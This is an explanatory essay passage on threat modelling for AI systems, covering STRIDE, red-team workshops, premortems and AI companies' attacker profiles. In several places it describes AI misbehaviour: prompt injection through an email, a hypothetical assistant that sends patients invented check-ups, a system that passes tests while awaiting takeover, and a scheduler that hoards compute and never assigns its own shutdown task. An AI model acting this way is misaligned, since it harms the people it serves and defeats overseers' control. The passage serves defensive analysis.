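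*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, explains where preparing for the worst case matters. Many safety schemes use a second AI system, a helper, to judge the main system's outputs. If developers train the main system to get good judgements from the helper, training will reward any output that gets one, including outputs that merely exploit the helper's mistakes. The "adversary" in that case may be no more than gradient descent. The risk is lower when the main system's training does not depend on the helper's judgements, as when the helper only inspects the finished model, but it rises again if the main system comes to understand its own situation.

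It is therefore useful to ask of any safety technique whether something in the process gets rewarded for defeating it. If nothing does, Pope's 99% is safe. But when a flawed judge assigns the rewards, training will tend to find the 1% of cases the judge gets wrong.

Pope had another objection, which gets less attention and may be stronger. Anyone can see whether an attack on a computer system worked, but AI alignment researchers often disagree about whether a proposal is broken. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 that machines should learn to value human happiness from faces and voices, and Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's proposal would work, but thinks Yudkowsky's reply refutes it only for people who already accept certain untested beliefs about how trained systems come to have goals. Learning by breaking things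 requires agreement on what counts as broken, which AI safety researchers have for jailbreaks but mostly lack for hidden goals.

Belrose and Pope restated the optimistic case late in 2023 in *AI is easy to control*, arguing in part that developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that having the numbers is very different from understanding them. He agreed that researchers could probably work out in time what the numbers mean, but said dangerous systems may arrive before they do. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes wrote that he would remain pessimistic even if controlling an AI system turned out to be technically easy, because competition and poor coordination could still lead to an AI takeover.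 Byrnes thus accepts much of the technical case for the sake of argument and attributes the danger to people and institutions, among whom self-interested opponents certainly exist.

More recently, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, criticized the evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they found to be vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables and analogies. This is a fair criticism of using analogies as proof, and it also applies to the analogies with passwords and space probes. It is a weaker objection to analogies that only suggest scenarios, provided somebody then tests those scenarios. The habits of security work do introduce a bias, though. People remember the expert who dismissed an attack that later succeeded and forget the one who warned of an attack that never came, so those who write threat lists have an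 incentive to make them longer.

### When a patch comes too late

The comparison with computer security is too reassuring in one respect. Software companies knowingly release imperfect products because they can patch flaws as people find them. AI developers have so far done much the same, retraining their models after users discover new jailbreaks.

The Viking 1 lander, the other probe in Yudkowsky's post, shows how that can fail. Its designers had foreseen that something might go wrong on Mars, so they built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after it had worked there for about six years, engineers sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including the ones that would have repaired the mistake, and engineers never regained contact.

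Patching an AI system likewise depends on conditions that the failure itself may remove. Developers have to notice the fault, which is harder if the system conceals its goals. They have to control every copy, because a patch does not reach a stolen one. They also need enough time. A two-week repair is quick for a website but too slow for a system that can do irreversible damage in a day. Soares says of fatal errors that "you die if you get it wrong", with no chance to retrain and try again.

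The people responsible can decide how pessimistic to be about each scenario on a list by asking whether they could still repair the system after that failure. If an assistant gives a dentist's patients the wrong opening hours, ordinary bug-fixing is enough. But if an assistant could copy itself to computers that its makers cannot reach, the safeguard has to be in place beforehand, because they could not repair it afterwards.

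## Setting the scope and working through a checklist

Somebody has to think of a scenario before anyone can decide how pessimistic to be about it. The standard way to produce many scenarios is to set the scope of the exercise and then work through a checklist. Researchers have measured how much people find and miss this way, and the results are worse than most people who make threat lists would expect.

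### Four choices before the list begins

A team has to choose which system to examine, which harms to count, whose actions to consider, and how long a period to cover. The dental practice with the AI assistant might examine the assistant, its mailbox and the booking calendar, and leave out the company that hosts the website. It might count harm to patients' privacy, money and health, and consider the actions of strangers, staff and the assistant itself. It might treat the list as valid until the supplier replaces the model behind the assistant, because a new model may behave differently.

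Each choice excludes some threats, and people easily forget that they excluded them. If the practice considers only strangers, its list will omit the dismissed receptionist whose password still works.

People can also disagree about which harms to list. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, imagines the Islamic State building an AI system that enforces Sharia law exactly as intended. People in the West might call that system malevolent, and the Islamic State might say the same of a Western system that enforces liberal democracy. A team that puts "malevolent AI" at the top of its list therefore still needs to specify whose standards it is using.

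### Yampolskiy's grid and the list of makers

Yampolskiy sorts dangerous AI systems by how they became dangerous and when. The cause may be a deliberate act, a mistake, something in the system's surroundings, or a change the system makes to itself. Each can occur before or after deployment, which gives eight categories.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a weapon, or an insider sabotages the software | A hacker reverses a goal, so that a system meant to cure cancer tries to cause it |
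| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that do not match human values | The system misunderstands a command, or a user gives a foolish one |
| Environment | People run a complete AI system from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit on which the system's friendliness depends |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops goals of its own | A system passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

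The grid is mainly useful for noticing omissions. A team whose entries all fall under "by mistake" has probably not thought about attackers. But the cells are very unequal, since one contains most of the work on misalignment and another contains alien signals, and the grid doesn't show which deserve more time. Yampolskiy admits that most problems fit several cells and that the line between the two stages blurs for a system that keeps changing itself. The line has also blurred for ordinary systems, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it and keep retraining it afterwards.

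In their 2016 paper on malevolent AI, Pistono and Yampolskiy also consider who would build it. They list eleven kinds of possible maker: militaries, governments, corporations, villains who want to rule the world, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people seeking "suicide by AI", psychopaths who want fame, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and AI safety researchers. They deserve credit for including researchers in their own field, on the grounds that an unethical one might build a problematic system to justify funding.

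They call the list very far from comprehensive, and its categories are also inconsistent and overlap. Some entries are institutions, others are motives or states of mind, and a criminal can also be a malicious hacker. The risk deniers do not want a malevolent AI, so they belong under "by mistake" in the grid. A more serious shortcoming is that the list omits each actor's means. It places a military beside a lonely man who wants to be famous, without noting that only the military has a budget.

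### Whom the companies worry about now

AI companies have since made the opposite choice. Many publish safety frameworks that set out how they will test their models for severe harms and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of possible wrongdoers in twelve companies' frameworks as they stood on 21 April 2026. The search covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which nearly all the frameworks set thresholds.

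Some frameworks describe the people who might misuse AI by their skill and resources. Amazon's refers to someone who is not an expert in the subject, and Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors". The most specific is from Magic, a smaller developer. For cyberattacks, it describes a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing. The frameworks from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any such person.

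Zhang objects that labels such as "well-resourced" and "expert" are too vague to design a test around. For example, a company testing whether a model would help a medium-skilled attacker has to decide how many attempts the attacker gets, which the label doesn't specify. The proposed remedy is to state six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND, a research organisation, had already defined five similar tiers of attacker for the theft of AI models. One tier is a single competent person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

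That is a clear improvement on "villains", but it loses the person's motive, which affects what safeguards work. A criminal who hopes to enjoy the money will avoid a service that keeps records and checks identities, while a member of a doomsday cult may not care about getting caught. A good entry would state both what the person wants and what they can afford.

The frameworks also cover a narrower range of threats because each applies to the company's own models. The wrongdoer is therefore usually an outsider who misuses or steals a finished product, which counts as deliberate harm after deployment in Yampolskiy's grid. Yampolskiy worried most about makers who intend harm from the start, but that case has little place in a document the maker writes. No company in Zhang's table lists its own management as a possible wrongdoer, although the 2016 list included corporations seeking a monopoly.

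The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is somewhat broader. It lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess: weapons of the same four kinds, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. Loss of control adds the "by mistake" and "independently" rows of the grid, where describing the attacker's budget doesn't help.

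The period matters most for developers who let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They cannot recall the model, so their list has to cover everyone who might use it for as long as copies exist. Yet Zhang found that major developers of such models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly not described publicly the people they worry about.

### STRIDE, step by step

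Once a team has set its limits, it needs a way to search for threats within them. Microsoft's STRIDE, one of the most widely used methods, is named after the initials of six types of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, divide the method into four steps.

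The analysts first draw a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. The diagram has four kinds of parts: external entities (people or outside systems), processes (running software), data stores (which hold information), and data flows (which connect the other parts). The analysts also write down their assumptions, for example that an attacker can read network traffic.

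They then look up each part in a table that lists the types of threat it faces. An external entity is open to spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A process is open to all six types.

For every pairing of a part with a threat type, the analysts consult a catalogue of twelve threat trees. Each tree starts from a general threat and branches into more specific ways it could happen, and the analysts decide which branches apply in light of their assumptions. For example, one tree has a branch in which an attacker secretly relays messages between two parties. The analysts discard that branch if the connection has no protection to defeat.

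Finally, they document each threat as a "misuse case", a short account of what the attacker does, with notes on how to prevent or detect it.

### An AI agent with a mailbox

The dental practice's assistant is a simple test case. It is an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, and it can read and send email and change bookings. The diagram has two external entities (the patient and the receptionist), one process (the assistant), two data stores (the mailbox and the calendar), and four data flows that link the assistant to the entities and stores. The table gives 2 checks for each entity, 6 for the assistant, 3 for each store and 3 for each flow, or 28 in all. A few hours' work on these checks might produce entries like the following.

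| Threat type | What it means | An example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as a legitimate user or program | A stranger writes as a patient and asks when the next appointment is |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | An intruder alters the calendar |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | The receptionist denies telling the assistant to cancel a booking, and no log can settle it |
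| Information disclosure | Someone sees what they should not | The assistant includes one patient's details in a reply to another |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users can't use the system | A flood of messages keeps the assistant from answering patients |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access reserved for others | An email contains instructions, and the assistant carries them out with the access of a staff member |

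The last entry in this list, prompt injection, is an attack specific to language models, but it fits an old category quite well. *LLM in the Middle*, a 2025 review of threats to systems built on language models, also works through the six types and gives each risk a severity score. The score for making a system waste its computing budget rises when the reviewers assume that an attacker needs no special access, so the assumptions from the first step affect the ranking as well as the list.

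The misaligned version of the assistant writes to patients about invented check-ups to fill the calendar. This could pass all 28 checks. The assistant sends the messages under its own identity, they arrive unaltered, only the right patient reads each one, and the assistant has permission to write to patients. The six types describe somebody doing what they are not allowed to do, but the assistant is doing harm with permissions that the practice gave it.

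The analysts can partly fix this by treating the assistant as untrusted, as if a stranger were operating it. They would then ask whether it might change bookings without permission, edit the log of its own actions, or use a password it finds in the mailbox. These questions cover an agent that exceeds its permissions, but not the invented check-ups, which require only the ability to send email. To cover those, the analysts also need to ask what harm each part could do with the access it already has, a question STRIDE doesn't include.

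The diagram also doesn't show time, which matters because an agent that remembers earlier conversations can pick up a bad instruction in March and act on it in June. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) offers a checklist for agents, laid out as a grid of an agent's layers against four time scales. The two longest cover threats that carry over between sessions, and threats that lie dormant or emerge as the agent's behaviour drifts. A team could use these as extra columns beside the six STRIDE types.

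Those columns are easier to fill in than to test. None of the ten agent security benchmarks in the survey covers either of the two longest time scales, so developers have no standard way to show that a defence against slow threats works.

### How much the students missed

A checklist might still be worth using if people who follow it find most of what it covers. Scandariato and colleagues tested this with master's students in computer science, who analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. In the main study, 41 students worked in ten teams over two successive years of a course. They had lectures on STRIDE, about 50 pages of documentation and the catalogue of threat trees. They began in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish at home. Two security experts then marked the reports independently and settled their few disagreements.

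The experts measured *precision*, the share of listed threats that were real, and *recall*, the share of real threats that were listed. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. The average team listed about 21 real threats and 5 false ones, and missed 39 real ones. It found 1.8 real threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

Most of the ten teams had below-average recall. Half found a quarter or less of the threats that applied, and the median recall was about 26%. The team with the smallest diagram found 53 threats and missed only 2, while another found 8 and missed 52.

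The experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it appeared in the catalogue and applied to the system. The students had the catalogue and still missed nearly two-thirds of the applicable threats in it. The study therefore measures how completely people work through a checklist. The share of all real threats that they find may be even lower, because missing a threat outside the catalogue did not reduce anyone's score.

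The teams spent about 25 hours on average, and the researchers found no link between a team's hours and the number of correct threats it listed, though with only ten teams they could have missed a modest effect. The researchers saw no particular threat that every team forgot, and thought the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. The trees for denial of service alone had 20 end points, and the teams overlooked almost three times as many threats of that type as they found.

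The students overestimated how complete their lists were. They rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and their comments in the final exams confirmed the overestimate. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more. They may have understood the task better, or finding many threats may simply make the work feel hard.

In the third year, another 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system that already had logins and access controls. Their diagrams were more than three times as large, and they spent almost three times as long. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, and only one expert marked their work, but the results followed the same pattern as before.

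STRIDE still improved the design, even though the list was incomplete. The third-year students also wrote security requirements before and after the exercise. Beforehand, all four teams left out how the system would check who its users were, although their instructions explicitly included it. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and monitoring of suspicious logins.

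Changing the order of the search seems to matter little. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students work through the diagram either part by part or by the interactions between parts. They found no significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour. They did not compare recall, where an earlier experiment had found a difference.

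### Starting from what matters

Professionals may do better than students, and they can also choose to skip threats that matter less. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Finding security threats that matter*, compared ordinary STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE at two companies in the car and truck industry. Teams using eSTRIDE first agree on what is valuable and why. If they mainly want to prevent anyone from altering a truck's software, they mark that on the diagram, follow the software from its source to the truck, and skip types of threat that would not alter it. Teams using ordinary STRIDE go through every part of the diagram and rank the threats at the end.

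The first company makes trucks and buses and does threat analysis daily. The second develops self-driving technology, and its participants were new to the method. At each company, one team of three or four people used each version on the same system.

| | Correct threats, STRIDE | Correct threats, eSTRIDE | Found by both | High-priority, STRIDE | High-priority, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
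| Truck maker | 12 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Self-driving company | 40 | 32 | 14 | 6 | 15 |

The two versions produced correct threats at about the same rate, but the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many important ones. Each company had only one team per version, so the difference could be due to the people rather than the method. The inventors of eSTRIDE also ran the study and judged the priorities themselves, although they checked the less clear cases with the companies. Still, the result is plausible, and it was similar at a second company with very different staff. It suggests deciding which harms matter before drawing any diagrams of an AI system.

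In an earlier account of the truck maker, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) give an example of a weak entry. The STRIDE team wrote, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described which data an attacker could collect and what it would give access to. Fifteen of the STRIDE team's 27 entries were too vague to judge. The 2019 account left those entries out of the calculation and gave the team a precision of 1. The later account counted them as wrong, which lowered the precision to 0.4. An entry such as "the AI could manipulate people" would raise the same problem, so readers of any threat list should ask how vague entries were treated.

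### Language models as analysts

Language models seem well suited to this work because they don't tire of going through a long catalogue. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave their own tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, diagrams and descriptions of two applications that programmers had deliberately filled with security flaws. Because the flaws were known, the researchers could check the results without relying on an expert's list. The tool's best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws, while Microsoft's older, rule-based threat modelling program covered 39. The new tool found all ten flaws in a banking application's AI customer support, and Microsoft's program found none of them.

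That is far above the students' recall, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms, and a tool that lists enough threats will cover every flaw. They tested their own product on only two applications, and an expert had to judge whether each threat matched a flaw. They also concede that GPT-5's training data may have included the applications, which they renamed to reduce the risk that the model would recognize them.

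Other tests were less favourable. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports tests of three models, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models quickly found plausible threats, including some missing from the answer key, but their lists were shallower and less reliable than experts' lists. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, asked eight small, openly available models to sort six threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE types. None was reliable enough, and extra training on security or telecommunications texts did not consistently help. Sorting a threat that someone has already described is easier than discovering one, though small models are a poor guide to what the best ones can do. AI companies have released much stronger models since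 all of these tests, so the scores are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

Stronger models will not automatically solve the problem of grading. *ThreatForest* (2026) used a panel of language models to grade the threats its system wrote with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper acknowledges that such graders can share blind spots with the model that wrote the threats. To check the panel, the developers used a judge from a different family of models, and the two agreed within one grade on 97.6% of the ratings. That agreement shows consistency, but both families may consistently overlook the same thing if they learned about security from much the same books and websites.

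### Estimating what nobody listed

Outside an experiment, analysts have no answer key to check their list of threats against. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, point out that threat analysis has no agreed definition of "done" and no guarantee of completeness, so analysts keep rechecking their material to reassure themselves. With two separate lists, they can roughly estimate the total number of threats, using a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake.

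Suppose one team lists 20 real threats, another lists 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all the other threats, then its 15 are 30% of the total, and the total is 50. As a formula:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / threats on both = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

Together the teams have listed 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different threats, which leaves an estimated 21 that nobody has listed.

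The same calculation can be applied to the figures from Tuma and colleagues, which come from real teams. At the truck maker, the estimate is 12 × 13 / 6 = 26 threats, of which the teams had listed 19. At the self-driving company, it is 40 × 32 / 14, or about 91, of which they had listed 58. By this estimate, even two teams together had missed about a quarter of the threats at the truck maker and more than a third at the self-driving company.

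The estimate is unstable when the numbers are small. In the first example, it would rise to 60 if the teams shared 5 threats instead of 6, and fall to about 43 if they shared 7. Somebody also has to decide whether two differently worded entries describe the same threat, and one such decision can change the estimate by ten.

A deeper weakness of the method is that it assumes a threat on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. Real threats differ in how obvious they are, and both teams will tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose a system has 100 threats, 20 obvious and 80 obscure, and two teams each find 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each team lists 16 + 8 = 24 threats. The lists share about 12.8 obvious threats and 0.8 obscure ones, or 13.6 in all. The estimated total is therefore 24 × 24 / 13.6, or about 42, instead of 100. The teams would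 think they had missed about 8 threats when they had missed about 66.

The obvious threats inflate the overlap, which makes the search look more thorough than it was. Threats that neither team could have noticed don't affect the calculation. If the teams search in different places, the overlap shrinks, which can make the search look less thorough than it was. This may have happened at the two vehicle companies, where the eSTRIDE teams deliberately skipped parts of the diagram that the others examined.

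The test of the GPT-5 tool is a rare case where the estimate can be checked against the true total. In the banking application, which had 63 known flaws, Adamov and colleagues report that one set of runs covered 54, another set with more documentation covered 52, and the two together covered 58. The two sets therefore shared 48. The estimate is 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, so someone without the answer key would have concluded that the combined list was practically complete. But both sets came from the same model and found mostly the same flaws, and both missed the other five.

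The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum when the teams have the same training and use the same checklist. Two teams that applied STRIDE to the dental assistant might agree on every entry, and the formula would then give them a perfect score even though both had left out the check-ups that no dentist ordered. A second list is more useful if it comes from people who search differently, for example in a workshop or a premortem, an exercise in which they assume the plan has failed and explain why.

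## Finding threats in group exercises

A group exercise can turn up threats that a checklist missed, provided somebody thinks of them and is willing to mention them. In February 2017, about 40 scientists, cybersecurity experts and policy specialists met at Arizona State University to try this for AI threats. Red teams played the attackers, blue teams played the defenders, and they argued over how AI could go badly wrong and what anyone could do about it.

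### The 2017 workshop

According to CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies threats to human survival, the event's organisers were Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond; the physicist Lawrence Krauss; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER. *Scientists gather to plot AI doomsday scenarios*, a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished in March 2017, describes the preparations. Planning began about two years ahead, and Krauss said that some of the gloomier backers found Horvitz too optimistic. As "homework", participants submitted worst cases, which had to be set five to 25 years in the future and rely on technology that existed or seemed possible. Participants with "winning" entries led the panels, with about four experts on each team. The sessions ran behind closed doors from 24 to 26 February.

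The participants' booklet, Arizona State University's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), became public in a US Justice Department document release. The copy used here comes from a third-party website, but its dates, topics and session chairs match what Bloomberg and CSER reported. The booklet sets out six sessions but doesn't give their hours.

| Session | The outcome to prevent | Chair |
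|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Automated traders deceive others on a large scale and adapt to avoid detection | Michael Wellman |
| Democracy, information and identity | Personal propaganda and convincing fakes leave the public with no agreed facts | Shahar Avin |
| War and peace | Armies under time pressure drop human checks, and a false signal starts a war | Bart Selman |
| Cybersecurity | A self-directing software weapon spreads beyond its target | Kathleen Fisher |
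| Goals and side effects | A system keeps taking more computing power | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Long-term social influences | People come to depend on AI advisers that nobody understands | Gireeja Ranade |

The booklet lists 29 people as team members or chairs. Six attacked in one session and defended in another. This probably helps, since someone who has just tried to break a system has a better idea of what its defenders overlook. Others stayed on one side. Nate Soares of MIRI attacked in both of the last two sessions, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, defended in both.

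The session on goals had the best-constructed scenario. A technology company uses a learning system to assign tasks to its computers, and rewards the system for getting them done quickly. It works well in a test on dedicated machines. A few months after the launch, the system runs short of memory, and an engineer changes a setting to let it spread its own work across the company's computers. More computing power helps it improve its score, so it creates more and more high-priority work for itself. The engineers eventually submit a task that would shut it down, but the system never assigns that task to a machine. They have to switch off the servers by hand, and some are in remote places.

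Nobody in this story is malicious or even especially careless, and a defender can see which step to change. The group found a kind of threat that is missing from STRIDE, the checklist of six threat types. STRIDE would probably miss the central step, because the scheduler has permission to assign tasks. The dental practice's assistant posed the same difficulty when it invented check-ups to fill the calendar.

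The format suited the last session less well. In its scenario, an AI health adviser starts as a useful gadget in the consulting room and becomes a system that governs how people live. By 2050 most people are healthier and happier, nobody can follow the system's reasoning, and there are oddly few disabled people. The story runs eight years past the organisers' 25-year limit. It also gives the red team no attacker to play, and the blue team has to prevent something that most people in the story want.

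Several other scenarios enlarged on existing problems, a tendency encouraged by the rule that entries be realistic. Traders already manipulated markets by hand, and campaigns already aimed advertisements at individual voters. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem. They think the main weakness of current AI risk analysis is that analysts cannot complete the list of possible catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities. Their remedy is to generate and refine catastrophic scenarios systematically and to combine them with quantitative estimates. The 2017 homework was an early, informal version of the first part. A looser realism rule might have produced stranger threats, but also more that a blue team could not work with.

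### The automated cyberattack

Participants in the cybersecurity session imagined software that a government builds to disrupt an enemy's computer networks. The target network is largely cut off from the outside, so the software has to make many decisions without input from its makers. The makers design it to hide and to survive attempts to remove it. Later, the technology reaches criminals, or the software misidentifies its location and damages something civilian, such as a flight control centre, and by then nobody can afford to remove it.

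Arizona State University's booklet predicted that such weapons would start to appear in less than 15 years. As evidence it cited a contest held in August 2016 by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which programs attacked and defended software without human help. The winning program then came last in a tournament against humans. The scenario's contributors expected programs to catch up with humans quickly, as they had in chess and Go.

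According to TechCentral, the blue team argued that such an attack would need a lot of computing power and communication, which would make it easier to detect. The red team replied that attackers could hide the activity behind something innocent, such as a popular, addictive video game. John Launchbury, who directed an office at DARPA, said the blue team had not done well.

Launchbury was on the red team, so an attacker was judging the defence. The attackers also knew the scenario better, since two of the four, Launchbury and Jeffrey Coleman, had contributed to the text in the booklet, compared with one of the four defenders, Ashish Kapoor. The verdict may still have been right, but it would have been stronger evidence coming from a neutral judge.

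The two sides may also have been arguing about different weapons. The written scenario describes software that has to manage with little outside communication, so a defender who plans to catch it communicating would have little to detect. The video game makes sense for a weapon that draws on many outside computers. If someone had written down how much computing power and communication the weapon needed, the teams could have settled which argument applied.

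Something similar happened in the session on financial markets. The blue team proposed a database of known attacks to recognise manipulators, much as antivirus software recognises malware. Wellman thought this could be useful in finance, and it should catch people who repeat an old trick. But the scenario concerned automated traders that adapt until known detection methods no longer catch them.

The booklet does suggest one safeguard against the cyber weapon, which is a kill switch or fixed lifetime built in by its designers. But the booklet admits that limiting the weapon while keeping it useful is probably very hard. The safeguard also depends on the goodwill of the people building the weapon.

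The organisers mainly wanted to start conversations, raise awareness and combine ideas from different fields. CSER reported "numerous actionable take-home messages", including more work on where AI safety and cybersecurity overlap, and new regulation for automated finance and healthcare. These are topics for further work, which is a modest result for a weekend with 40 experts. The scenarios may have been more useful, though only later events could show whether they described the right threats.

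### Assuming that the plan has failed

Unlike a red team, a *premortem* needs no one to play an attacker, only a plan. Collins's *The premortem* summarises the procedure that the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons. They take turns reading out one reason each, beginning with the project manager, until all the reasons are recorded. Afterwards the manager uses the list to improve the plan.

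In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had previously been silent pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. Neither the problem nor the shortcut had come up in earlier meetings.

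The 30% figure that people usually quote for the premortem comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, the only research Klein cited. Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened improves the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. The study does not support the word "correctly". As Collins points out, it found about 30% more reasons but did not assess their quality.

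Even if a premortem had helped the average team of STRIDE students find 30% more real threats, the team would still have missed more than half, finding about 27 out of 60 instead of 21. The gain would be smaller if the extra reasons were mostly duplicates or unrealistic.

A later experiment, which Collins also describes, measured the quality of the risks that teams found. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan and suggest changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70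 on both.

The torpedo plan came from a real case, and the panel knew which unexpected risks had caused trouble in it. The premortem teams were also better at finding those risks. This is the best evidence for the method because it compares the teams' lists with what went wrong, rather than only counting entries. But it covers a single plan and about 20 teams, and AI developers have few comparable cases to check their lists against.

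The premortem also affects confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu by one of five methods. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group. A team that finishes by writing solutions may therefore gain confidence from solutions that nobody has tested. It is hard to say whether the students ended up with the right amount of confidence, since nobody carried out the plan.

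### Cadets, and working alone or together

The thesis *Improving Planning* tested the premortem on plans that people carried out. In its first experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military method of checking a plan. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer to plan or to carry out the exercise. This result is encouraging because the experiment measured performance. But a team in a field exercise sees within minutes whether its plan worked, while the designers of a safeguard against a rare disaster may wait years to find out.

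The second and third experiments compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people who assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons for failure and solutions. Among 82 people who assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. An advanced AI system is closer to the unfamiliar plan, so this result slightly favors using the premortem there.

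In both experiments, the two methods also produced different kinds of reasons. This difference may matter more than the totals, so a team with two hours might gain more by spending an hour on each method than by spending both on the better one.

The third experiment also found that groups came up with more solutions than individuals, as would be expected when several people are compared with one. A fairer test would compare a group of four with four people who work separately and merge their lists, because an organiser has to choose between those two arrangements. The result is consistent with Klein's procedure, in which people find the reasons alone and look for remedies afterwards, but it is not strong evidence for it.

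### A premortem for a terrorist attack

The most prominent recent example for AI is *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues published at Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026. They assume that a major attack using AI has occurred and ask which earlier choices made it possible. They use current evidence about AI models and the institutions around them, so the paper follows the premise of a premortem more than Klein's procedure. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur and two illustrative scenarios.

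In an interview by Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said the work might help prevent the attack. If it doesn't, it might make the debate afterwards quicker and better informed, so that governments can prevent a second or third attack. This second purpose is unusual for a threat list but quite sensible. After a disaster, people look for someone to blame and pass laws in a hurry, and it helps to have an analysis that nobody wrote to excuse their own part in it.

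The Belfer paper counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Casper said the team took these thresholds from the definitions of a critical incident or risk in certain AI laws. The thresholds let people determine whether a major attack has happened, which would be harder with a vague term like "an AI catastrophe". People could still disagree about how much the AI system contributed, since terrorists have killed people without AI.

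The paper looks for mistakes by three groups: the developers who train the models, the distributors who make them available, and governments. This is better than listing malicious actors, because the group responsible for each mistake could avoid it. A developer can test its safeguards before releasing a model, but can do little about a terrorist's motives.

Two of Casper's expectations show how hard it is to make a prediction falsifiable. Casper expects the attack to involve a cyber, biological or chemical weapon, the areas that companies and government institutes already test for. A large AI-assisted bombing would prove that wrong. Casper also expects that the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded leading closed-weight model, which its developer keeps on its own computers. That covers nearly every model a terrorist might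 use. It excludes a closed model with good safeguards, but after an attack few people would call its safeguards good. This prediction can be tested only if someone defines "poorly safeguarded" before the attack.

Predictions are still an improvement on scenarios alone, because a scenario is only an illustration and its author isn't wrong if it doesn't come true. But all nine predictions concern the first major attack, so they can't be tested unless one happens. If one does, a few misses would not discredit the work. If each prediction independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all nine were right would be 0.8^9, or about 13%, and the expected number of correct predictions would be about seven.

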